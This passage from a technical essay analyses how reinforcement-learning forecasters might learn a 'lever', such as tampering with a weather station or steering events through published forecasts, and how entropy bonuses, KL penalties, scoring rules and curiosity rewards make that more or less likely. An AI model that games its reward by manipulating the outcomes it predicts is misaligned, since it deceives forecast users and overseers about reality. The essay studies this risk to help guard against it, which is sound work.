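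The difference in loss is small compared with the noise in single outcomes, so detecting it takes many events. With forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45, the difference in average loss exceeds twice its standard error after about 1,900 events. With forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6, this takes only about 430 because the forecasts are further apart. If the event's probability moved by 0.1 per unit of forecast instead of 0.5, the narrower pair would need about 48,000 events. Eight days of training in FutureWorld provide only about 2,560 events with outcomes on time. Such a run could detect a very strong influence common to all its questions, but it would probably miss a weak one.

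Training for accuracy also tends to remove the variation. When the forecast doesn't affect the event, moving it by 0.2 in either direction at random adds 0.04 to the average loss, so a learner does better by settling on one number. In general, the added loss is the variance of the forecasts times 1 − 2s, where s is the change in the event's probability per unit of forecast. Random variation therefore adds less loss as s rises, doesn't change the average loss at s = 0.5, and lowers it when s is above 0.5.

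#### When several forecasts share one event

All of this assumes that each sampled forecast is scored against its own outcome, but the rollouts in a FutureWorld group share one. Suppose a group has two rollouts, which forecast 0.35 and 0.45, and the developers publish one of the two at random. If they publish 0.35, the event has a 37.5% chance, and the two rollouts have expected losses of 0.235 and 0.240. If they publish 0.45, the chance is 42.5%, and the losses are 0.250 and 0.245. Averaged over both cases, each forecast loses 0.2425, exactly what it would lose if the event had a 40% chance whichever forecast was published.

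The low forecast makes the event less likely, but this benefits both rollouts, so subtracting the group's average score removes the benefit. The same cancellation happens in larger groups if the policy spreads its forecasts symmetrically. It also happens if the developers publish the group's average forecast. GRPO training on shared live events would therefore do little to reinforce steering through the published forecast, even with plenty of random variation. A trainer would recover the slope by comparing scores across different events, or by using a simulator in which every rollout has its own outcome. If nobody sees or acts on the training forecasts, they have no influence for the variation to reveal.

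#### Forecasts without randomness

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when recorded data are enough to work out how predictions affect outcomes. They assume that the prediction depends on a person's features and that the outcome depends on both. If the same features always produce the same prediction, it is impossible to separate the prediction's effect from that of the features without further assumptions. For example, a lender that always predicts a high risk for people with a certain history cannot tell whether the history or the resulting interest rate caused their defaults. A model in which the prediction has no effect would fit the data equally well.

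Randomness in the predictions solves this problem, because people with the same features then receive different predictions. Noise that an institution adds to protect privacy would provide this randomness. The researchers prove that the effect is then identifiable for any new model whose predictions fall within the range that the old model could have produced. They also find two ways to identify the effect without randomness, but these depend on assumptions about the form of the relationship. For example, when a model sorts people into classes, the analyst can compare people just above and just below a cut-off. In tests on census data with simulated effects, giving a supervised model the earlier predictions as an input made it worse at anticipating outcomes under a new model when none of these conditions held. Any one of the conditions was enough to avoid this.

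This work concerns an analyst who wants to know the whole relationship between predictions and outcomes. A policy-gradient learner needs much less information, since it can gradually improve its score based only on which of two nearby forecasts scored better on average. Both the analyst and the learner need forecasts to vary in ways that the features do not explain.

### Exploring on purpose

Several groups have designed methods for finding the performative optimum directly. They usually consider a bank or an online platform that wants the lowest loss after its model has changed people's behaviour, so they aim to measure and use that effect.

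Miller and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to add a small random change to the model's parameters, deploy the result, measure the loss, and multiply the loss by the change. The average of these products over many deployments gives the direction in which performative risk rises. The method requires no knowledge of how the data respond, but it is reliable only if the performative risk is convex, so that following the slope down leads to the lowest point. For a single forecast with a Brier score and a linear response like the one above, the risk is convex as long as the event's probability moves by no more than half as much as the forecast.

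For a model with d parameters, direct perturbation takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk. Miller and colleagues reduce this to about d/Δ with a two-stage method. They first deploy randomly chosen models and fit a linear equation for how the data shift with the parameters, then use the equation to calculate the best model. This method assumes that the model's parameters shift the data linearly. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters and a target of 0.01 would need a million samples by direct perturbation and a thousand by the two-stage method. In a simulation of credit scoring with weak influence, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while direct perturbation had not fully converged after a million. With strong influence, the researchers could not get direct perturbation to work, despite extensive tuning.

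*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses variation that training has already produced. Its method, performative gradient descent, begins with ordinary updates that ignore the data's response. It then compares the last several deployments to estimate how the data changed with the parameters, and adds the part of the gradient that the ordinary updates left out. In the running example, successive rounds of retraining produce the forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, and the event's frequency after each forecast p already fits the line 0.2 + 0.5p. No one has to randomise the forecasts, but once they settle at 0.4, they provide no further information about how the event's frequency changes with the forecast.

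Compared with ordinary retraining, performative gradient descent cut the loss by more than a factor of ten in a simulated regression problem and by about 9% in a simulated spam filter. Izzo and colleagues assume that the data follow a distribution of known form and that people react at once to each new model. Their convergence proof covers a model with one parameter and a convex performative loss. The method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so it can't be applied to all the weights of a language model. The same three researchers address slower reactions in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), where the data depend on both the current model and the population's earlier state.

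If the risk isn't convex, following local slopes can lead the learner to a poor solution, so it has to explore more widely. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, treat the choice of model as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees how well it did. Deploying one model reveals a whole distribution of outcomes, which their algorithm also uses to score every other model. Only the further shift in outcomes that deploying another model would cause remains unknown, and the algorithm bounds that shift by assuming a limit on how strongly a model can influence outcomes.

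Suppose the learner publishes a forecast of 0.4, sees the event happen 40% of the time, and knows that changing the forecast shifts the event's probability by at most half as much. The loss at 0.4 is then 0.24. A forecast of 1 could raise the probability to 70% at most, so its loss would be at least 0.30, and the learner can discard it without trying it. The same reasoning rules out every forecast above 0.45. The learner can't rule out a forecast of 0, whose loss could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, so it has to try low forecasts. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the optimum without assuming convexity. However, the number of deployments can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which good models differ, and the guarantee depends on the learner knowing a valid limit on how strongly forecasts influence events.

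*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) extends these results to policies that act over many steps. Chen and Huang study an agent whose policy changes both the rewards and how its environment behaves. Earlier methods repeatedly retrained the agent and reached only stable policies. Chen and Huang instead perturb the policy itself, and give the first proof of reaching the performative optimum in polynomial time. Their proof requires adding an entropy term to the objective and making it strong relative to the environment's response, so the policy it finds is optimal for the combined objective. They also assume that the agent visits every state often enough.

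Influence can also make learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves a trade-off between changing data and learning from them. More aggressive interventions improve outcomes, but what the model has learned generalises less well. The paper relates this to the choice in reinforcement learning between gathering information and collecting reward.

These papers' estimates of how much exploration is needed do not transfer directly to a language-model forecaster. Most of the estimates depend on the number of parameters in a model that its developers deploy as a whole, whereas a policy that samples its forecasts varies one number per question, which is a far smaller space to explore. On the other hand, a bank applies one scoring model to thousands of similar borrowers, while a forecaster's questions may differ so much in how people respond to the forecasts that knowing the effect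 on one question would help little in predicting the effect on the next.

### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Proper scoring rules guarantee that honest reports score best, but only when forecasts cannot affect events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine how much of this guarantee remains when the forecast does affect the event. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast has been made.

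They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that an honest forecast scores best when forecasts affect events. For any such rule and any forecast that gives no outcome a probability of 0 or 1, the world could respond to forecasts in a way that makes that forecast the only honest one but lets a dishonest one score better. This is true even if a change in the forecast must always change the event's probability by a smaller amount. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

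The slope has two parts, and under any proper rule the part with the outcome held fixed is zero at an honest forecast. An honest forecast can therefore be the best one only if the other part, which comes from the event's response, is also zero. With the Brier score, this requires either that the event does not respond to small changes in the forecast or that the honest forecast is exactly one half, where both outcomes receive the same penalty.

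However, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues limits this dishonesty. For yes-or-no events and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. If the probability moves by at most 0.1 per unit of forecast, the error is at most five percentage points. In 948 simulated problems with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. Those responses were often strong, so this average is weak evidence of how dishonest a real forecaster would be.

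For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence is limited. But any rule that does this must penalize the same small misreport exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained on their own version of such a rule might forecast much worse near one half than near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

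Some training procedures can produce honest forecasts even though the scoring rule alone cannot ensure them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent with the outcome held fixed both do so under suitable conditions, because neither optimises the forecast's effect on the event. Honest forecasts can still differ greatly in their consequences. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. A forecaster that maximises its score would favour 10% or 90%, which each have an expected loss of 0.09, over 60%, which has an expected loss of 0.24. Retraining does not select among the three by score, but it leads to 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any starting point above it.

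Boeken and colleagues propose two ways to make correct forecasts possible and rewarding. One is to forecast the event separately for each response people might make, such as the number of infections with and without social distancing. If the forecast affects the event only through that response, it doesn't change these conditional probabilities. Ordinary scoring rules can still fail, because the forecast may affect which response people choose, and the outcome may be easier to predict under one response than another. Boeken and colleagues show that, where the causal structure allows it, this approach works if the designer also ties the score to the decision-maker's interests.

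The other proposal is to score only the gap between the forecast, p, and the probability it brings about, q. The expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and steering can reduce it by lowering the second term. Scoring by an estimate of (p − q)² alone removes the incentive to make the event more predictable. In the running example, this score is lowest at 0.4, and a learner that samples forecasts around 0.4 would stay there. But a single yes-or-no outcome cannot give an unbiased estimate of (p − q)², because the average of any score based on one outcome is linear in q, while (p − q)² is quadratic. Two independent outcomes under the same forecast, y₁ and y₂, are enough, because the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to (p − q)². A lender with many similar borrowers could collect such pairs, but an event that happens only once provides just one outcome.

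## Does an entropy bonus make a learner more likely to find and keep a lever?

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions open to it. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a), its entropy is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. One that chooses evenly among 100 actions has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6, the maximum for 100 actions. An entropy bonus adds α × H(π) to the expected reward that training maximises, where H(π) is the policy's entropy and α is a coefficient the developer sets. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) traces the method to 1991 and describes large benefits in robotics and games but little or none in language models.

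### A push that needs no reward

Reward can strengthen an action only after the policy has sampled it. The entropy bonus depends on the probabilities of all the actions, so it can make an action more likely even if the policy has never sampled it.

In the earlier two-option model, θ is the log odds of using the lever, p is the probability of using it and Δ is the gain of 0.2025. The bonus changes the average update to θ from η × p(1 − p) × Δ to

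η × p(1 − p) × (Δ − αθ)

While the lever is rare, θ is negative, so the bonus also pushes the lever's probability up. At a probability of 0.1%, θ is about −6.9, and with α at 0.1 the bonus contributes 0.69, more than three times as much as the lever's own gain. The plain gradient then takes about 1,300 steps to bring the lever to 50%, compared with about 3,900 with α at 0.01 and about 5,000 without a bonus.

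The factor p(1 − p) still applies, however, so if the policy uses a lever only once in a million rollouts, that rate hardly changes. The bonus would also give the same 0.69 to a rare action that gained nothing. Once the policy uses the lever more than half the time, θ is positive and the bonus pushes against using it. With α at 0.1, the two forces balance when the policy uses the lever 88% of the time.

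### The lever's final share

A forecaster has many more than two ways to handle a question. Suppose it has 100 strategies, of which 99 are honest and earn the same reward, while the lever earns 0.2025 more. The policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy gives each strategy a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward. The lever's share is therefore

exp(0.2025/α) / (exp(0.2025/α) + 99)

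The lever's share of rollouts is 1.2% when α is 1, 7.1% when α is 0.1, and nearly 100% when α is 0.01. It is 50% when α is about 0.044.

Soft actor-critic (Haarnoja et al., 2018) applies the same objective to decisions over many steps. The best policy is then proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total of later rewards and entropy bonuses that the learner can expect after an action. With α at 0.01, ten extra steps with an entropy of 1 each add 0.1 to Q, about half the lever's gain, whether or not the steps achieve anything.

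A strong bonus thus keeps the learner trying the lever but also stops the lever from dominating. Even at the 1.2% share, the lever appears in about 96% of training steps with 256 rollouts, compared with 23% for a lever at 0.1%. But if a developer starts with a strong bonus and later reduces it, the learner has already found the lever and the bonus no longer holds it back. If a bonus of 0.1 has brought the lever to 7.1% and the developer then switches it off, the plain gradient takes only about 90 more steps to bring the lever to 50%.

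In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried a similarly shaped schedule on mathematics problems. For the first half of training, the model learned only from answers that scored no better than their group's average, which raised its entropy. The researchers then phased in the better answers, and entropy fell. Average accuracy was 44.9%, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. The schedule made the model explore and then commit, but there was apparently no rare, valuable strategy to find.

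The bonus also affects the forecast itself. If the event doesn't respond to the forecast, the Brier loss grows with the square of the distance from the true probability, and the best policy under an entropy bonus of weight α draws its forecasts from roughly a normal distribution with variance α/2. With α at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and the variation raises the average loss by 0.005. This variation lets a policy-gradient learner detect that its forecasts move events. Training for accuracy alone would remove it, but an entropy bonus preserves it.

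### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers of language models often use a different restraint, a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the actions the current policy takes. With this penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Equivalently, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey, the gap between the current and reference models' scores is proportional to the value of each action.

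The lever's final share depends on how common it was at the start under a KL penalty, but not under an entropy bonus. The table compares the two for the same gain of 0.2025.

| Coefficient (α or β) | Entropy bonus, 100 strategies | KL penalty, lever starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.75% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 5.4% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 46% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

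A moderate KL penalty keeps a rarely used lever rare, but a penalty with β at 0.01 is too weak to do so. Even a learner that initially used the lever one time in a million would use it 99.8% of the time if it trained long enough to reach the optimum.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model picks every action with equal probability. That reference is reasonable when the learner chooses among 100 sensible strategies, but it pulls a language model, which chooses among a hundred thousand tokens (words or parts of words), towards random text.

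Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training them, leaves it out on the grounds that such models have to end up far from the model they started as. A forecaster trained with this recipe would lack the restraint described in the right-hand column.

### Does randomness protect against a wrong reward?

Eysenbach and Levine argue in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that an entropy bonus makes a policy robust to some errors in its reward. If so, a bonus might protect against levers, because a score that rewards tampering is an error in the reward.

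The core of the argument can be shown with the 100 strategies. Suppose an adversary knows the policy and subtracts an amount δ from each strategy's reward, where δ can be negative. The average of exp(δ/α) over the strategies must not exceed 1, so the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. The most damaging choice is to subtract α × ln(100π) from a strategy with probability π, which reduces reward most for the strategies the policy uses most. The policy's expected reward after this attack equals its original expected reward plus α times its entropy, minus a constant. Maximising expected reward plus α times entropy is therefore the same as maximising expected reward under the adversary's worst attack.

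This holds only for errors up to a certain size. The adversary can never lower one strategy's reward by more than α × ln 100, which is 0.46 when α is 0.1 and 0.046 when α is 0.01. Suppose tampering with a weather station is really worse than an honest forecast by 1, on the score's scale, but scores 0.2025 higher. The reward is then wrong by about 1.2, which is too large an error for either bonus to guarantee anything.

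The bonus still reduces harm because the policy uses the lever less. With α at 0.1, expected harm is about 7% of what it would be if the policy always used the lever. But this figure depends on having 99 equally good honest strategies. If only one is good and the other 98 score 0.2 lower, the policy uses the lever in 35% of its rollouts and the poor strategies in 61%.

I think the larger problem is the comparison itself.

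Without an entropy bonus, a learner ends up always using the lever only if it finds the lever during training. If it starts out using the lever in 0.1% of rollouts and training stops before that rate rises much, it still uses the lever about once in a thousand rollouts. A learner that has converged with a bonus of 0.1 uses it about 70 times as often. The robustness result does not cover this case because it compares only optimal policies.

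### Why entropy collapses in language models

Language models usually lose too much randomness during training. Their entropy drops steeply early on, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Jin and colleagues trained a model that began with an entropy of about 0.37 per token, equivalent to choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens. After ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch, its entropy was 0.018, so its choices were almost deterministic.

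Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw the same drop in every kind of run that had no countermeasure. They fitted a simple relation between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

On this account, a model's performance improves as its entropy falls, and can't exceed b − a, the value when entropy reaches zero. They also derived that entropy falls when the actions that are already likely also have high advantages, because training then concentrates probability further. Rewarding a rare action raises entropy.

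Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, add that penalising a common token raises entropy and penalising a rare one lowers it. They agree with Cui and colleagues on the direction of the effects, but their formula predicts the entropy change at individual tokens much better. Its rank correlation with the measured change was 0.61 to 0.72, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for Cui and colleagues' estimate.

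When a policy begins to favor a lever, the lever is still a rare action with a high advantage, so entropy rises at first as the policy uses it more. In the two-option model, entropy rises until the policy uses the lever half the time, then falls. A developer who monitored only entropy could mistake the rise for healthy exploration.

Jin and colleagues traced entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A model that learned only from tokens with advantages of zero or more ended with an entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.88 for one that learned only from tokens with advantages of zero or less. Collapse was also worse when they made more updates per batch of rollouts or used less varied training questions. A forecaster trained on thousands of near-identical temperature questions might therefore lose its variety sooner than one trained on a broad mix.

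It is less clear that improving performance requires lowering entropy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a competition mathematics exam kept rising and surpassed that of the run whose entropy had collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to 0.63. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove a seven-billion-parameter model's entropy close to zero early in training, yet the model still scored 71% on a standard set of mathematics problems.

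Shen proves that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A policy whose entropy has collapsed has therefore nearly stopped learning, so it is unlikely to find a new lever. Anything that keeps entropy up gives the policy more time to find one.

### Why plain bonuses disappoint

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy for collapse, but a language model can be random in a very large number of useless ways. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.005. By step 40 its entropy had exploded. The distribution for the first token was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the text was largely meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion.

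Small errors accumulate over a long answer. If flattening the distribution adds a 0.1% chance that any given token derails the answer, 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty also grows as the answer continues, since one strange token makes the next harder to predict.

Shen gives a more formal reason. The guarantee for a policy trained with a bonus includes an error term that grows with the length of the response and the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and is larger when good responses are scarcer. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a response of 1,000 tokens, a single best response and a bonus coefficient of 0.002, the term is about 23, which makes the guarantee uninformative on a task where the total reward is at most 1. Shen also tested the bonus on a toy problem with 100,000 actions. It helped when 10 or 15 of the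 actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were. A lever that depends on one particular tool call looks more like the case with few optimal actions.

Measured gains on real models are mostly small. Shen's plain bonus raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.0% to 45.2% for one model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for another. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain, from 34.9% to 40.8%, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. But their baseline was weak, because ordinary GRPO had lowered the model's accuracy from 37.8% before training to 34.9%.

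These coefficients are far below those that restrained the lever in the calculations above, and GRPO's normalisation makes the difference larger still. If the lever always adds the same amount and nothing else varies, the normalised gap between using it and not using it is at least 2. At the token where an agent decides whether to call the tool, that gap is at least 2,000 times a bonus coefficient of 0.001. A coefficient low enough to keep the text readable is much too low to stop a lever that raises reward from taking over. It also does very little directly to help a rare lever become more common, and would help mainly by delaying collapse.

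### What the newer methods do to a rare action

Several newer methods try to preserve entropy without flattening the distribution over the whole vocabulary. They differ in how they would treat a lever the policy rarely uses.

DAPO introduced *clip-higher*, which loosens a limit on how far each update can go. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the rollouts were sampled. A token at 90% never reaches this limit, but a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28%. If the limit held exactly, a rewarded lever would need at least 35 rounds of rollouts to grow from 0.1% to 50% under the old setting and at least 26 under the new one. The higher limit doesn't help the policy sample the lever in the first place, but it lets the lever's probability grow faster once it has been sampled and rewarded. Adding clip-higher raised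 DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 36 to 38. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the limits themselves raise or lower entropy, and that tuning them can keep it from collapsing.

Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the few tokens that drive the entropy collapse, which are both likely and highly rewarded. Their Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training runs, prefers Clip-Cov to a global bonus because it leaves all other tokens alone. Neither method would affect a lever while it was rare, but they might hinder it somewhat once it was common. In one Clip-Cov run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, however, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses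 hit the length limit and stopped giving a final answer in the required form.

Other methods keep the bonus but calculate it over fewer tokens. Shen's version ignores the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary at each position and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a set range. It raised the two averages to 46.8% and 64.4%. Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to the *nucleus*, the smallest set of tokens that together hold most of the probability, and to the positions where the model is least certain. They also aim for the model's initial entropy rather than the maximum. Restricting the bonus in this way prevents gibberish, but it also means the bonus no longer encourages the agent to try the rarest levers. If an agent calls the lever's tool 0.1% of the time and does one other thing otherwise, the tool call is outside the nucleus and the bonus does not make it more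 likely.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage, so that training gives more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up entropy collapse, because entropy changes fastest at uncertain tokens, whether it is rising or falling.

Three comparisons on seven-billion-parameter models give the following average accuracies, in per cent. The first comes from verl's *Recipe* (2025), a training-software documentation page that summarises the work of Cui and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

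| Method | verl | Jin and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy control | 38.6 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| Entropy bonus | – | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 44.0 | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 43.5 | 44.5 |
| Entropy added to the advantage | – | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| Best method proposed by the same researchers | 40.6 | 45.7 | 46.1 |

Each group's method scores highest in that group's own comparison, and most of the advantage of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov disappears when others test them. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that applies only when entropy falls below a target. It scored 45.4% when the target was the initial entropy and 43.1% when the target was 0.2. Larger models may benefit more. On a 32-billion-parameter model, verl reports 45.8% for GRPO and 52.2% for KL-Cov.

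All of these tests used mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, so they are weak evidence of how much entropy control would improve a forecaster, whose rewards are much noisier. One result hints that it could help with overconfidence. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO their model assigned higher probability to its own answers, right and wrong alike, and that a small entropy bonus reduced this. But they measured the model's confidence in its wording, and a forecaster also states a probability for the event, which can be badly calibrated even when the wording is varied.

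### Varied words and varied strategies

More entropy doesn't necessarily lead a learner to try more strategies. Yang and colleagues point out that most exploration methods for language models act on individual tokens, so a model can produce many different texts that all follow the same plan.

A forecaster can earn a bonus on average entropy almost entirely by varying its wording. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats each, and one of them determines whether it uses the lever. The whole response has an entropy of about 300 nats. An even choice about the lever would contribute at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while raising the entropy of the wording by 1% would add about 3 nats.

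Token-level randomness can still help a learner find new strategies when it falls on the right tokens. Raising the probability of each step from 10% to 15% makes the full sequence for the earlier six-step lever about 11 times as common. Jiang and colleagues try to do something like this by applying their bonus to the least certain positions, which are often words such as "Then" or "Once" that set the direction of the reasoning.

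*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a forecaster with tools. An agent was trained to answer questions about the layout of objects in photographs, and it could use a tool to zoom in on part of the image. At the start, it used the tool in about 20% of rollouts.

| Training | Final tool use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 2% | 59.2% |
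| Extra reward for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| No tool | 0% | 58.1% |
| No tool, entropy bonus | 0% | 57.8% |

The entropy bonus made the agent look at a wider range of regions. The average overlap between the areas it zoomed in on fell from 0.55 to 0.49, while their relevance to the question stayed the same. The bonus improved accuracy only when the tool was available, but it did not keep the agent using the tool. Kim and colleagues needed an adaptive coefficient to get these results, because fixed ones either had no effect or led to repetitive and mixed-language text.

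A forecaster with access to a lever might likewise try its tools in more varied ways early in training. Whether it kept using them would depend on the reward. Use of the zoom tool faded as the agent learned to answer well without it, but a forecaster that honestly predicts an uncertain event cannot earn as much reward as one that uses a lever to make the event nearly certain.

Some methods seem to widen strategies as well as wording. If a model's attempts differ in substance, it should solve a larger share of problems at least once in many attempts. With 64 attempts, Jin and colleagues measured 75.8% for Clip-Cov and 71.3% for ordinary GRPO, although just making one update per batch instead of four gave 74.4%. Cao and colleagues measure variety in meaning directly with *semantic entropy*, which they calculate by grouping responses that reach the same final answer and taking the entropy over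 the groups. They order the training questions from low to high semantic entropy and add KL penalties on the tokens where the model is most certain. This raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 8 to 32 attempts from 61.6% with GRPO to 68.6%. A plain entropy bonus reached 65.3%.

Grouping by final answer would miss a lever, however, because a rollout that forecasts 95% after careful research and one that forecasts 95% after running the fan would land in the same group. A developer who wanted variety in how the forecaster works would have to group rollouts by what they did, such as their sequence of tool calls. A bonus on that entropy would come much closer to the calculation with 100 strategies. It would raise a lever from 0.1% to at least 1%, and the lever would rise further unless the coefficient were strong.

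## Do novelty and curiosity rewards draw a learner towards things it can influence?

An action-entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading probability across actions, regardless of where they lead, while novelty and curiosity rewards depend on what the learner observes after it acts. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) explain in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that entropy over actions usually produces variations around a single main path, while entropy over the states a learner reaches can lead it to take several paths.

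Novelty and curiosity rewards are *intrinsic*, meaning that the training software computes them from the learner's own experience and adds them to the task reward. At the weather station, the total would be the negative Brier score plus a bonus for what the forecaster observed. Running the fan changes those observations, so the forecaster could receive a bonus for running it before learning to use it to improve its score. The size and duration of that bonus depend on whether the method rewards rare observations, surprise, learning or control.

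### Rare observations

The basic count-based bonus for a state that the learner has visited N times is β/√N, where β sets the size of the bonus. The square root is there because the uncertainty in an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Plain counting works in a small grid but not in a video game, where almost every screen is new and so nearly all the counts are zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a *pseudo-count*. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation, and compare the probability ρ it gives an observation just before seeing it with the probability ρ′ it gives the same observation just after. If the model were a simple tally in which this observation made up N of n entries, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations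 for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives an observation a probability of 1%. The pseudo-count is about 1 if seeing the observation once more raises that probability to 2%, and about 10 if the probability rises only to 1.1%. Similar-looking observations share some of the count because the model generalises between them.

Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a bonus reward of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N estimates how many times the agent has seen the current state. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where most earlier agents scored close to zero, their agent learned to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

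A count-based bonus would reward a forecaster for running the fan if the density model scored the result as unusual, but it would give the same reward for an equally unusual error message.

### Surprise

Prediction-error curiosity trains a *forward model* to predict what the learner will observe next, and rewards the learner when the model is wrong. Raw images are a poor prediction target. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict each leaf's position, so a learner rewarded for errors in predicting the image would stay curious about the leaves forever.

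Their remedy is to predict a small set of features instead of the image. A network converts the observations before and after an action, s and s′, into feature vectors φ(s) and φ(s′). An *inverse model* then has to work out from the two vectors which action the learner took, and training adjusts the features to make this easier. The forward model uses φ(s) and the action to produce a prediction φ̂(s′), and the learner receives

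(η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η scales the reward. The leaves contain no clue about the action, so nothing in training pushes the features to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover both the things an agent controls and the things that affect it but that it cannot control, such as a car driven by someone else. The training task directly encourages only features for things the agent controls. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features learned this way may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

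This selection is close to the opposite of what a forecaster needs. At the weather station, a jump in the reading helps the inverse model predict whether the fan ran, so the features would represent the jump. Clouds don't help with that prediction, so the features could omit them, although clouds matter a great deal for an honest forecast. The reward would therefore come mostly from surprise at the effects of the learner's own actions, rather than at the weather. However, the inverse model compares consecutive observations, so if the reading arrives only the next evening, after the rollout has ended, the features will represent the tool's confirmation message instead.

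The method rewards effects that the learner can cause but cannot yet predict, rather than control as such. Once the forward model has learned what the fan does, its error shrinks and so does the reward.

*Random network distillation* (RND) does not use a forward model. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train a network to match the output of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed, on the observations the learner has collected. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. This difference is small for familiar observations, because the first network has been trained on similar ones, and usually large for unfamiliar ones. RND therefore rewards rarity, as a count-based bonus does, but measures it through prediction error.

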